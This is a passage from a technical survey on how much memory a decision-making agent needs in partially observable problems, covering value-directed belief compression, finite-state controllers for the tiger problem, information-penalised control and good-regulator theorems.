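| "Right", lamp reads on | 0.141 | 0.009 | 0.797 | 0.053 |
| "Right", lamp reads off | 0.009 | 0.141 | 0.053 | 0.797 |

These four vectors are linearly independent, so after one round the subspace has all four dimensions and the method does not compress the belief at all. With ten lamps, the same calculation gives 2,048 dimensions. The lossless compression ends up predicting observations, although its definition requires it to predict only rewards.

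The compressed belief must include the lamp again because a plan may branch on its readings. One such plan is "listen, then open the right-hand door if the lamp reads on, and listen again if it reads off". With a discount factor of 0.95 and the tiger on the left, this plan is worth 7.8 if the lamp is on and −1.3 if it is off, so an agent that has forgotten the lamp cannot calculate the plan's value. The agent would never choose this plan, but the matrix conditions apply to every plan.

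They also cover every belief. Suppose an agent starts out knowing that either the tiger is on the left and the lamp is on, or the tiger is on the right and the lamp is off, with equal probability. After hearing "left" and reading "on", it would put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.988 rather than 0.85, so the lamp is worth watching for this agent. An agent that starts with independent beliefs about the tiger and the lamp never reaches such a belief, but the algorithm does not use the starting belief.

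Merging the irrelevant reports before compressing brings the subspace back to two dimensions. If the agent treats "left, on" and "left, off" as the same observation, the matrix for the merged report is the sum of the two old ones, which is the matrix for hearing "left" without a lamp reading. The agent still has an optimal policy from an independent start, because lamp readings never change $p$. But someone has to know in advance that the reports are safe to merge, because the algorithm does not discover this.

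Preserving the value of all plans is therefore a much stronger requirement than preserving the value of the best one. Poupart notes that a few columns might be enough if they only had to span the value vectors of the plans in the optimal policy, but does not explore the idea. It would work here because the rule of opening a door at a lead of two does not depend on the lamp, so every plan it uses has a value vector of the form $(x,x,y,y)$.

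Poupart also describes value-directed compression as a form of bisimulation. His condition compares the beliefs that follow each observation before rescaling them, so it accounts for how probable each observation was. That makes it stricter than bisimulation on reward alone, which could ignore the lamps.

### Stopping early

When a lossless compression is too large, the agent can accept one that meets the conditions only approximately. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest entry of $R_a - F\tilde R_a$ in absolute value, and let $\varepsilon_T$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $T^{a,o}F - F\tilde T^{a,o}$. Poupart proves that the compressed model misjudges the value of any policy by at most

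$$\varepsilon_V \le \frac{\varepsilon_R + \gamma\,|O|\,\lVert\tilde V^*\rVert\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $|O|$ is the number of observations and $\lVert\tilde V^*\rVert$ is the size of the largest compressed value. The policy that looks best in the compressed model then loses at most $2\varepsilon_V$.

The method in the 2002 paper searches for a good $F$ by alternating between two linear programs, one that adjusts the compressed model and one that adjusts $F$. Poupart's thesis describes a method that is several orders of magnitude faster. It runs the Krylov algorithm, but at each step it adds the candidate vector that is furthest from being a linear combination of the existing columns, and it stops at a chosen number of columns. A least-squares fit then gives $\tilde R_a$ and $\tilde T^{a,o}$. Because the algorithm reaches distant rewards last, the compressed model tends to be more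 accurate for short plans than for long ones.

In the four-state problem, stopping after two columns leaves the space of vectors $(x,x,y,y)$. When the tiger is on the left, the observation "left, on" has probability 0.797 or 0.053, depending on the lamp, and the least-squares fit replaces both with their average, 0.425. When the tiger is on the right, the average is 0.075. The ratio of the two averages is 17/3, the same as for "left" alone, so the lamp reading is a coin toss in the compressed model. The truncated method thus merges reports that differ only in the irrelevant lamp reading, without being told to, and its policy is optimal if the tiger and lamp are independent in the initial belief.

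The error bound does not predict this success. Here $\varepsilon_R$ is zero but $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.372, which puts the bound on $\varepsilon_V$ above 800, although an optimal agent earns only 19.4 from a fresh start. The value of $\varepsilon_T$ also doesn't show whether truncation is safe. If the lamp were a clue to the tiger's side, as in the earlier variant, the reward vectors and the matrices for listening would not change. Two columns would again make the agent ignore the lamp while it listens, and $\varepsilon_T$ would again be 0.372, but the agent would be discarding useful evidence.

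### Test problems

Poupart tested the method on four problems small enough to solve without compression. In one, a robot buys coffee and delivers it to a user. In another, an automated travel agent works out a customer's departure and destination cities despite errors in speech recognition. In the other two, an administrator maintains seven networked machines. A machine fails more often when a neighbour is down, and the administrator learns its status only by pinging or rebooting it.

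| Problem | Hidden states | Lossless dimensions | Dimensions enough for a near-optimal policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee delivery | 32 | 7 | 4 |
| Spoken dialogue | 433 | 31 | 7 |
| Seven machines in a ring | 128 | 128 | 50 |
| Seven machines on three branches | 128 | 128 | 50 |

"Near-optimal" here means close to the best policy that the same solver found without compression. The network problems have no lossless compression, but 50 dimensions are enough for good decisions.

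Four standard maze problems had no lossless compression, and their lossy compressions were too numerically unstable for the solver to work. Poupart's explanation is that the first four problems have several state variables that interact only in limited ways, while the mazes do not.

In *VDCBPI* (2004), Poupart and Boutilier had already applied the truncated method to networks of 16 to 25 machines. The largest has 33,554,432 hidden states, which they compressed to 250 dimensions or fewer. They compared the resulting policies with a hand-tuned rule that reboots or pings the machine most likely to be down. On the branched networks the compressed policies did better, earning a reward of 164.8 against 152.3 with 25 machines. On the rings the rule was slightly ahead at 25 machines, with 152.3 against 151.4. The compressed policies are therefore competitive with the rule, but nobody knows the optimal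 reward for problems of this size, so we can't tell how much reward the compression lost.

### Compressing beliefs in order to reconstruct them

*Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression* (Roy, Gordon and Thrun, 2005) starts instead from the observation that a robot moving through a building is usually unsure of its position in only a few ways. Its belief tends to be one or two compact clusters of probability that move, spread and shrink. The beliefs it holds in practice therefore lie near a low-dimensional surface, even if the map has thousands of cells.

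The standard tool for finding such a surface is principal components analysis (PCA), which fits a flat one by minimising squared error. It suits beliefs poorly, since its reconstructions can contain negative probabilities and its worst errors fall where the true probabilities are near zero. Roy and colleagues use a version called exponential-family PCA, which represents a belief as

$$b \approx e^{U\tilde b},$$

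with the exponential taken entry by entry. $U$ is a matrix shared by all beliefs and $\tilde b$ is the short list of numbers for one belief. The fit minimises

$$\sum_s \Big(e^{(U\tilde b)(s)} - b(s)\,(U\tilde b)(s)\Big)$$

over a sample of beliefs. This is equivalent to minimising an unnormalised form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The exponential keeps every reconstructed probability positive and allows the surface to be curved.

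The usual POMDP solvers don't work on the curved surface because they need values to be convex in the compressed belief. Roy and colleagues instead plan over a finite set of points on the surface. To find where an action leads from one of these points, they reconstruct the full belief, run the Bayes filter on it, compress the result and move to a nearby point. Compression reduces the computation needed for planning, but the method still uses the full belief.

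Their test maze has 200 states, in two circular corridors that look alike except when the agent uses a special sensing action. The agent's beliefs have three degrees of freedom. Ordinary PCA needed 10 to 15 components to represent 500 sampled beliefs well, while the exponential version needed four. In simulated robot navigation, five components were enough for a map of 799 states and six for one of about 2,000. In one corridor task, a robot that acted on its most likely position declared the wrong place to be the goal about half the time. The robot with five components drove past the goal to a laboratory door to check its position, then came back.

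The hardest task was to find a person wandering through a building, on a map of 20,230 cells. A policy using six components had a search time surprisingly close to that of a controller that could always see the person. A policy using ordinary PCA with 40 components did about six times worse than the best policy using the exponential version.

Roy and colleagues say that value-directed compression has the right objective, because it distinguishes only beliefs that differ in value, but they criticize it for being linear. The lamp calculation qualifies their praise, since the method also distinguishes beliefs that differ in value only under some plan that perhaps nobody would follow. The tiger problem also shows the drawback of linearity. With ten independent lamps, a lossless linear compression needs 2,048 numbers, although every belief the agent can reach has the form $e^{U\tilde b}$ with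 only twelve numbers in $\tilde b$: one for the tiger, one for each lamp and one for the overall scale.

But ten of those twelve numbers describe lamps. If the agent could keep only eleven, dropping the tiger would add the least reconstruction error. Lamp readings are more reliable than tiger reports and the lamps never change, so beliefs about them move further from even odds, and an even guess reconstructs them less well. In *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, Poupart and Boutilier had already argued that a small KL divergence is not necessarily the right aim for an agent that has to act. Poupart summarises that earlier work as showing that a policy can be much worse even when the divergence is small, and can lose nothing when it is large.

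### The 2015 re-examination

*On the Linear Belief Compression of POMDPs* (Wang, Crook and colleagues, 2015) reports two faults in value-directed compression as a practical method. Both come from small errors that the lossless theorem assumes do not occur.

First, the compressed values can grow without limit. Ordinary value iteration converges because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. In the compressed problem, this factor can be as large as $\gamma\lVert FF^\dagger\rVert$, where $F^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse used in the least-squares fit and the norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. The algorithm does not keep this factor below 1. On a maze called Hallway2, Wang and colleagues saw values diverge even though the compression error was only about $10^{-10}$. Poupart's error bound does not rule this out, because it contains the compressed value and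 becomes infinite along with it.

The second fault concerns negative entries in $F$. Solvers save time by discarding any plan whose value vector is less than or equal to another plan's in every entry. That test is valid for ordinary beliefs, whose entries are never negative, but a compressed belief can have negative entries, and then the solver may discard the better plan. Poupart anticipated this problem and recommended adding a constant to all rewards to make them nonnegative, which keeps every column of $F$ nonnegative too. In the tiger problem, adding 100 turns the door vectors into $(110,110,0,0)$ and $(0,0,110,110)$.

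Wang and colleagues measured the damage on Hallway2 and on a coffee problem that must be larger than Poupart's, since their compressions of it kept 200 or more dimensions:

| Method | Coffee reward | Hallway2 reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No compression | 11.16 | 0.34 |
| Lossy, fixed number of columns | 10.88 | 0.24 |
| "Lossless", columns added by error threshold | −14.36 | 0.23 |
| "Lossless", columns added by numerical rank | −5.52 | 0.01 |

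The versions that should be lossless did worst because they keep columns that are almost linear combinations of earlier ones, which magnifies rounding errors. The theorem still holds in exact arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues propose a replacement that forces $F$ to be nonnegative, uses $FF^\top$ in place of $FF^\dagger$, and penalises a large $FF^\top$. It chooses $F$ to reproduce a sample of beliefs, so, like exponential-family PCA, it has no built-in tendency to discard information about a lamp. On four problems with 2,653 to 12,545 states, compressed to 100 or 200 dimensions, it beat two earlier methods of the same family. It earned 63 to 97 percent as much reward as SARSOP, a planner that works with uncompressed beliefs but considers only those close to beliefs that good policies reach. SARSOP was also much faster, counting compression time. Compression did better only on a dialogue problem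 with 4,096 states and 807 observations, where SARSOP did not finish in an acceptable time and the compressed policy made about three correct decisions for every wrong one.

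## The smallest memory that can carry out one good policy

Value-directed compression preserves the value of every conditional plan because an agent that is still choosing between plans has to compare them. Once it has chosen, it no longer needs those values. To open a door when one side leads by two reports, an agent doesn't need to know what its own plan or any other is worth. It only has to know what to do now and remember enough to know what to do later.

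Carrying out a good policy can therefore take much less memory than finding it. The smallest memory needed to carry out a finished policy can be defined exactly, without referring to hidden states or rewards.

### Which histories can share a memory state

Take a deterministic policy $\pi$ and consider only the histories that can occur while the agent follows it. To keep the argument simple, suppose that every observation always has some chance of occurring. A continuation $w$ is a sequence of further observations, with the policy supplying the actions in between. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent under $\pi$ if

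$$\pi(hw) = \pi(h'w) \quad \text{for every continuation } w.$$

This includes the empty continuation, so equivalent histories lead to the same action now.

The agent can use the equivalence classes as its memory. Each class determines an action, because the policy takes the same action after every history in the class. The agent can also update the class after each observation. If $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent and the same observation $o$ follows both, the two longer histories are also equivalent, because any continuation of them is a continuation of $h$ and $h'$ that begins with $o$.

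No deterministic memory with fewer states can carry out $\pi$, because it would have to alias two histories that are not equivalent, giving them the same memory state. For some continuation, $\pi$ responds differently to the two histories. But the memory goes through the same states in both cases, so the agent responds the same way and departs from $\pi$ in at least one.

This is the reasoning behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about the smallest machine that can recognise a formal language. *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Stanford, 1988) applied the same idea to strategies. It defines a strategy's complexity as the number of different strategies it turns into after different histories, which equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that can play it.

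Policy equivalence drops distinctions that the earlier definitions kept because of actions the policy never takes. Under bisimulation, the agent had to remember a lamp that affected only the penalty for pressing a button no sensible agent would press. A policy that never presses the button acts the same on histories that differ only in the lamp, so it doesn't need to remember the lamp. It also doesn't need to remember a lamp that gives the agent a reward whatever the agent does.

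The classes belong to one policy, however. If ties make several policies optimal, some of them may need less memory than others.

### Five memory states for the tiger

In the tiger problem, the optimal policy from a fresh start is to listen until one side leads by two reports and then open the other door. Its histories fall into five classes, one for each net count of "left" reports from −2 to +2:

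| Memory state | Action | Next state after "left" | Next state after "right" | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | Open left door | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 25.1 |
| −1 | Listen | 0 | −2 | 0.15 | 21.4 |
| 0 | Listen | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 19.4 |
| +1 | Listen | +2 | 0 | 0.85 | 21.4 |
| +2 | Open right door | 0 | 0 | 0.970 | 25.1 |

The agent needs only the first four columns to act. The last two are for an outside observer.

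The policy has three actions but five memory states, because the agent must respond differently to the next report in each of the three states where it listens.

The value from a fresh start is 19.37 at a discount factor of 0.95. Let $V_k$ be the value at count $k$. By symmetry, counts of 1 and −1 have the same value, and a report agrees with a lead of one with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. Therefore

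$$\begin{aligned} V_0 &= -1 + 0.95\,V_1,\\ V_1 &= -1 + 0.95\,(0.745\,V_2 + 0.255\,V_0),\\ V_2 &= 6.68 + 0.95\,V_0, \end{aligned}$$

where 6.68 is the expected payoff of opening the door. Solving these gives $V_0 = 19.37$.

Removing even one memory state greatly lowers the return. A deterministic four-state memory that can open both doors has only two listening states left. The best memory of this kind opens one of the doors after a single report and earns about −20.3, slightly less than an agent that listens forever. If the agent instead never opens one of the doors, it must listen forever whenever the prize is behind that door, so it could earn at most −9.5 even if it were told where the tiger was.

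The count of five assumes that the memory state alone determines the action. *My Brain is Full* (2013) distinguishes such controllers from finite-memory policies with a looser link between memory and action. If the tiger agent can use its latest report directly when choosing an action, four memory states are enough: −1, 0, +1 and "just opened a door".

Adding the ten unrelated lamps does not change the table, since the agent looks only at the tiger report. Its memory stores nothing about the lamps, but each memory state corresponds to exactly one value of the tiger posterior. The narrower claim that a compressed agent tracks the posterior over the relevant part of the state therefore still holds in this example.

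### When the memory does not determine the relevant posterior

The correspondence between memory states and posteriors depends on the starting belief. Kaelbling and colleagues draw the optimal policy as a "plan graph", essentially a finite-state controller, in which each node stands for a region of beliefs. An agent with an unusual starting belief picks the node for its region and follows the arrows from there.

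Suppose the tiger agent begins its first round with a probability of 0.55 that the tiger is on the left, and every later round with the usual 0.5. In the first round, a lead of two reports raises the posterior to 0.975 for the left or 0.963 for the right. Both are above the threshold of about 0.960 for opening a door, and a lead of one is not enough, so the five-state controller is still optimal. But after one report of "left", the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.874 in the first round and 0.85 in later ones. The memory state is +1 either way, so the posterior can't be recovered from it.

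The same is true when a lamp is a very weak clue to the tiger's side. The lamp never changes the best action, so an agent with the smallest memory ignores it.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose an agent hears one report of which of two doors hides a prize. A dial shows how reliable the report is, as a whole-number percentage from 51 to 99. The agent then walks down a corridor, learning nothing more, and earns 1 for opening the right door and 0 for opening the wrong one. The best policy is to open the reported door whatever the dial showed.

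While it walks, the agent needs only two memory states, one for each side the report could have named. An information state must distinguish all 98 possible values of the posterior along the corridor, because the expected reward of each door depends on the dial. The two-state memory supports an optimal policy even though its reward error is at least 0.24 under the test for an approximate information state.

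In this example, the hidden variable determines the reward, yet the agent does not need the variable's posterior probability. The example therefore also refutes the narrower claim, at least if that claim is about every agent that acts optimally with little memory. An observer who knew how often each dial setting occurred could use the agent's memory state to calculate the probability that the prize is on the left. The same calculation is possible for any memory, and its result is an average over dial settings, not the posterior given what the agent saw.

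### Finite-state controllers

Researchers have studied memories of this kind since at least the 1970s. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* defines a finite-state controller as a set of memory states, a rule that assigns an action to each, a rule for moving between states after each observation, and a rule for choosing the initial state.

It is easy to evaluate a controller when the model of the problem is known. If memory state $i$ has action $a_i$ and moves to state $\ell(i,o)$ after observation $o$, its value when the hidden state is $s$ satisfies

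$$v_i(s) = R(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s',o} T(s,a_i,s')\,O(s',a_i,o)\,v_{\ell(i,o)}(s').$$

Each pair of a memory state and a hidden state has one linear equation. The tiger controller has ten equations, and solving them gives memory state +1 a value of 24.7 if the tiger is on the left and 3.0 if it is on the right. Weighting these values by 0.85 and 0.15 gives the 21.4 in the table.

Finding a good controller is harder. Sondik published a method in 1978 that divides the space of beliefs into regions and assigns an action to each. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (Hansen, 1998) explains that nobody knew how to evaluate a policy in that form, so Sondik's method first had to convert the policy into a finite-state controller. The conversion was so complicated that the method went unused in practice.

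Hansen's method improves a controller directly. It first solves linear equations for the current controller's value. It then looks for better one-step plans, each with an action and, for every observation, an existing memory state to continue from. If a new plan is at least as good as an old memory state in every hidden state, it replaces that memory state. If it is better only for some beliefs, the method adds it as a new memory state. Finally, the method removes memory states it no longer needs. Unless the controller is already optimal, each round produces one that is at least as good from every belief and better from some.

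On nine small test problems, with about nine hidden states on average, this method was usually much faster than improving a value function directly. At the loosest tolerance, one network problem took 259 seconds instead of 10,735. Five of the problems had small optimal controllers. On the others, the method built controllers with up to several hundred memory states without reaching an optimum. Hansen concludes that a problem's difficulty depends mainly on how large a controller good performance requires, not simply on the number of hidden states.

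Hansen's method needs beliefs to decide which new plans are worth adding, but an agent can run the finished controller without them. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about their plan graph, which the agent executes by following an arrow after each observation, without ever calculating a probability.

A problem with few hidden states can still need a large controller. Kaelbling and colleagues report that if listening is right only 65 percent of the time, the agent should wait for a lead of five reports, which takes eleven memory states. They know of no general bound on the size of an optimal plan graph in terms of the size of the problem. Some problems have no optimal finite controller, and for these Hansen's method can only produce successively better approximations. For such problems the belief may be more compact in one sense, since it is a short list of numbers, although each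 number can take infinitely many values.

### Enough for acting, but not for learning

The equivalence classes are defined for a policy that already exists, and a learner that starts with so little memory may never find that policy. In an example adapted from *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005), an agent chooses between actions A and B twice. At the first choice, A gives a reward of 0 and B gives 1. If the agent chose A first, both actions give 3 at the second choice. If it chose B first, A then gives 0 and B gives 1.

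The policy "A, then B" is optimal and earns 3. To carry it out, the agent has to remember only whether it is making its first or second choice, because the first is always A. But a learner with this memory tries both actions as its first choice and finds that they lead to the same memory state. Since B's immediate reward is 1 higher than A's, the learner settles on B and earns 2. Jong and Stone credit McCallum (1995) with the point that the distinctions needed to express an optimal policy may not be enough to learn it.

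Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) proved theorems that make this warning precise for agents that can see the state. They ranked five kinds of abstraction by how much each preserves, from the full one-step model down to the optimal action alone. Walsh, Li and Littman restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Planning with an abstraction gives an optimal policy if the abstraction preserves the optimal action and its value. If it preserves only the optimal action, planning can produce a poor policy, and so can Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, though methods that search directly among policies may still succeed.

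Their example is a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the values of all actions requires both coordinates and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates. The best action alone depends on just one coordinate, but an agent that plans with only that coordinate gets a suboptimal policy.

An agent may also have to learn a lot before it discovers what it could have ignored. Jong and Stone studied a simulated taxi with 500 states, in which the passenger's destination does not matter until the passenger is in the taxi. Their statistical test detected this from 25 separate runs of Q-learning, each of about 75,000 steps. They then used the result in new tasks. As a safeguard, the learner kept all the variables and could choose whether to hand control to a routine that ignored some of them, so it could learn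 to avoid the routine wherever ignoring them did harm.

The effect of pressure to use little memory can therefore depend on when it is applied. Applied to a finished policy, it favours something like the five-state table. If it is too strong while the agent is still learning, the agent may settle on a worse policy. An agent that learned with plenty of memory, however, may keep storing things its final policy does not use.

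### When the memory is too small for any optimal policy

Sometimes an agent's memory is set in advance, and the agent has to do as well as it can with it. Sinha and Mahajan call such a memory an agent state and study policies that choose actions from it. If the agent state is an information state, the best fixed deterministic rule does as well as any other policy. If not, the agent may gain by randomising or by changing its rule over time.

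A puzzle known in game theory as the absent-minded driver shows why randomising can help. A driver passes two junctions that look the same and cannot remember whether one has already gone by. Turning off at the first earns 0, turning off at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1. A driver who always turns off earns 0, and one who never does earns 1. A driver who continues with probability $p$ at each junction earns

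$$4p(1-p) + p^2,$$

which reaches 4/3 at $p = 2/3$. One bit of memory would be worth much more, since a driver who could tell the junctions apart would earn 4. Sinha and Mahajan give an example in which the agent observes and remembers nothing. At a discount factor of 0.9, it does best by choosing one of its two actions with probability of about 0.39.

Sinha and Mahajan's example of a rule that should change over time is an endless row of cells. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the right, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The correct action is the same in every cell except cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one. The agent remembers only its current observation, which many cells share. At a discount factor of 0.95, the best fixed deterministic rule earns 7.3, while a rule that uses the time step to follow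 the pattern earns the maximum of 20. They also prove that an agent whose rule can change over time gains nothing more by randomising.

A clock is a form of memory, though, and here its reading grows without limit. A comparison of memory sizes should include the clock, because an agent without an external one would have to count the steps itself.

When a designer can choose how the memory changes as well as how the agent acts, randomness may be more useful in the memory updates than in the actions. *Should I Remember More Than You?* reports Kalai and Solan's (2003) result that, in a class of deterministic environments, the best automaton with a given number of states never needs random actions but may need to move between its states at random. A two-state memory cannot count to ten, but it can wait ten steps on average by switching with probability 1/10 at each step. Hansen (2012), in *Sparse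 Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, describes a faster way to improve controllers with random rules. It relies on each memory state usually having only a few nonzero probabilities, however large the controller is.

### Paying for memory by the bit

Counting memory states gives a state the agent uses constantly the same weight as one it rarely uses. Information theory provides a measure, in bits, that accounts for how often each state is used. In the long run, the tiger agent spends 36 percent of its steps at a count of 0, 36 percent at +1 or −1, and 27 percent at +2 or −2, so its memory state carries about 2.2 bits on average. If the agent also remembered the settings of the ten lamps, its memory would carry almost ten more bits once it had taken enough readings to be nearly sure of them. Neither measure gives the length of the program that runs the controller.

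If every bit has a price, an agent can decide how much of each thing to remember. Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, work this out for linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems. They begin with a controller that has no memory and must act on a compressed version of its latest observation. It minimises

$$J + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,I,$$

where $J$ is the average cost of controlling the system, $I$ is the information that passes from observation to action at each step, and $1/\beta$ is the price of that information.

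The solution splits the state into separate components, or modes, each of which is a combination of the original variables. Let $\lambda_i$ measure how much the agent can reduce its cost by observing and controlling mode $i$. The controller ignores every mode whose $\lambda_i$ is no greater than the price. For the others, it retains a fraction

$$1 - \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_i}$$

of the variance in its estimate and replaces the rest with noise. The table applies this rule to four modes:

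| Price of information | Mode worth 8 | Mode worth 2 | Mode worth 0.5 | Mode worth 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the penalty on information rises, the controller stores every mode less precisely and drops the least valuable ones first. It stores nothing about a mode that is useless for control unless the penalty is zero. For simplicity, the table holds each mode's value fixed. In the full solution, these values also change with the penalty, because weaker control lets the system drift further.

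Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II*, add memory by treating it as part of the outside world, so that reading it is like using an extra sensor and writing to it is like controlling an extra variable. The agent is then penalized for all the information that passes from its old memory and latest observation into its new memory and action. Fox and Tishby prove that the memory can be an estimate of the state without any loss of performance.

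This supports the narrower claim about beliefs, at least in linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems. An agent penalized for each bit it remembers can do as well as any other linear controller by remembering an estimate of the valuable part of the state. This estimate is less precise than the posterior mean given the full history, and it omits some modes altogether, even ones that affect the control cost.

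The example is a pair of masses joined by springs and dampers. The state is the position and velocity of each mass. The agent gets noisy readings of the two positions and can push on both masses. As the penalty on information falls, the controller with memory takes on more modes in four steps, while the controller without memory stops after two. At the second and fourth steps, which involve memory, the information rate jumps up and the cost jumps down. Just before each of these jumps, a little extra memory would lower the cost by less than it would add in information penalty, so the controller adds none until a substantial amount becomes worthwhile. The controller with memory comes close to the lowest possible cost with very little information and fewer than four modes.

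Fox and Tishby consider only linear controllers, which are not always the best ones when memory is limited, and their numerical method does not always find the best linear one. The tiger controller is not linear. Its memory keeps the count exactly from −2 to +2 and cannot represent a larger lead, so it is not a blurred estimate.

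## When varied tasks force an agent to keep predictive beliefs

The five-state memory for the tiger problem works because the agent's task never changes. Suppose the agent listens for a while and only then learns whether it has to open a door, predict the next report or name the lamps that are on. While listening, it doesn't know which task it will get, so it could later need anything it forgets. The strongest reply to the case for small memories is that they suit an agent with one task, but an agent that faces many may need something close to the full posterior.

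The reply grew out of an older theorem about control, whose title promises more than its proof delivers.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied a regulator that sees the state $S$ of a system and makes a response $R$, which together determine an outcome $Z = \psi(R,S)$. The regulator is successful if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. According to their theorem, the simplest successful regulator follows a fixed function from system states to responses.

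To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator randomises between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not successful. Every response it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without changing the result. "Simplest" means only that the regulator does not randomise unnecessarily.

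Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system and conclude that a brain must model its environment. But the function can be trivial. If the tiger agent can see behind the doors and always opens the one with the prize, the outcome is certain and the entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero if the agent always opens the door with the tiger, or if it listens forever. An agent that listens forever responds in the same way wherever the tiger is, yet it counts as a model of the tiger's position. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reject Conant and Ashby's interpretation of the theorem because a constant policy is no evidence that an agent has modelled anything.

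Wentworth first replaced entropy with expected reward and let the regulator see only some evidence $X$ about the state $S$. The best response then depends on the evidence only through the posterior over $S$, so a regulator that doesn't vary its responses needlessly will respond the same way to any two pieces of evidence that give the same posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the corresponding result for entropy, which is harder to prove because the best response to one piece of evidence can depend on the responses to others. It also stresses that these theorems describe a regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. A commenter on that post objects that an ordinary room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything.

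### A memory formed before the task is known

Wentworth's main repair adds a memory and a delay. The agent sees the evidence $X$, stores a summary $M$ and loses access to $X$. It then learns $Y$, which determines its task, and has to act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. The reward depends on the action, the hidden state and the task.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the memory must contain as little information as possible while still allowing optimal action in every task. Second, the tasks must be varied enough that, whenever two pieces of evidence give different posteriors over $S$, the best action differs in at least one task. Under these conditions, the memory has exactly one value for each posterior.

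If the memory had the same value for two different posteriors, the agent would act identically in a task where they require different actions, and would be wrong in at least one case. If it had two values for the same posterior, it would store a distinction that no task could use. Wentworth avoids some complications with ties by assuming that the optimal policy is unique. The memory can encode the posterior in any form, such as the net count of reports in the tiger problem.

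The result depends mostly on the richness condition. If the tiger agent has only one decision to make, at the usual payoffs, it should open a door when the posterior probability that the tiger is behind the other one is above 0.9. It can therefore treat leads of two and three reports alike. It has to distinguish them only if some task has a stricter threshold. For example, if the payoff is 1 for finding the prize, −100 for finding the tiger and 0 for declining, then opening the door has an expected payoff of −2.05 at a lead of two and +0.45 at a lead of three. Forcing the agent to distinguish every lead requires tasks whose stakes vary without limit.

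However much the stakes vary, the agent has no reason to remember the lamps unless some task depends on them. Varying the stakes only forces it to know the same things more precisely. To need the full posterior, it must also face tasks that vary in subject matter, which force it to know about more things.

Wentworth's agent is also exactly optimal, so it must remember a distinction even if only one task in a million depends on it. Real agents make mistakes, so to apply the argument to them, we need to know how much performance an agent loses by forgetting something.

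### Recovering a world model from a policy

Richens and colleagues made the argument quantitative for agents that see the whole state and receive a goal as an instruction. The goals in their proof are choices between two options. For example, the agent may have to commit with its first move to one of two outcomes, then try an action ten times. In one outcome, at most $k$ attempts lead to a certain state, and in the other, more than $k$ do.

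If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, an optimal agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 2 or less and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 3 or more. Someone who knew nothing about the environment could infer from this switch that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. With a hundred attempts, the range would be only about 0.01 wide.

The theorem covers imperfect agents as well. Let $P$ be the true probability of a transition. If the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible for every goal with up to $n$ ordered steps, then an observer can use its choices to compute an estimate $\hat P$ with

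$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. But if the agent only pursues goals for the next step, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities, even when the agent is optimal.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents mastered longer goals.

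This result covers only knowledge of how the world changes. Nothing is hidden from these agents, so they have no use for a posterior over the current state. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables, and they point out that an agent does not necessarily plan with the model its policy encodes.

### Betting on what happens next

Nayebi addresses hidden states by having the agent bet on the outcomes of tests. A test $T$ consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may occur in the observations that follow, such as "listen once and hear 'left'". Let $p_T(h)$ be the probability of the event after history $h$. The agent bets for or against the event, the environment carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. These tests also define a predictive state representation, but here they are tasks the agent has to perform.

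The margin $m = |p_T(h) - \tfrac12|$ measures how far the bet is from a coin toss. The best bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability $w$, it wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m - 2mw$. Its normalised regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it gives up, is therefore

$$\delta = \frac{4m}{1+2m}\,w.$$

Wrong bets near a coin toss cost almost nothing, while wrong bets at a large margin are expensive. Write $c(\gamma) = 4\gamma/(1+2\gamma)$ for the cost of a certain mistake at margin $\gamma$. If the agent's average regret over histories and tests is $\bar\delta$, and a fraction $q_\gamma$ of its bets have a margin of at least $\gamma$, then its average probability of betting wrongly on those is at most

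$$\frac{\bar\delta}{q_\gamma\, c(\gamma)}.$$

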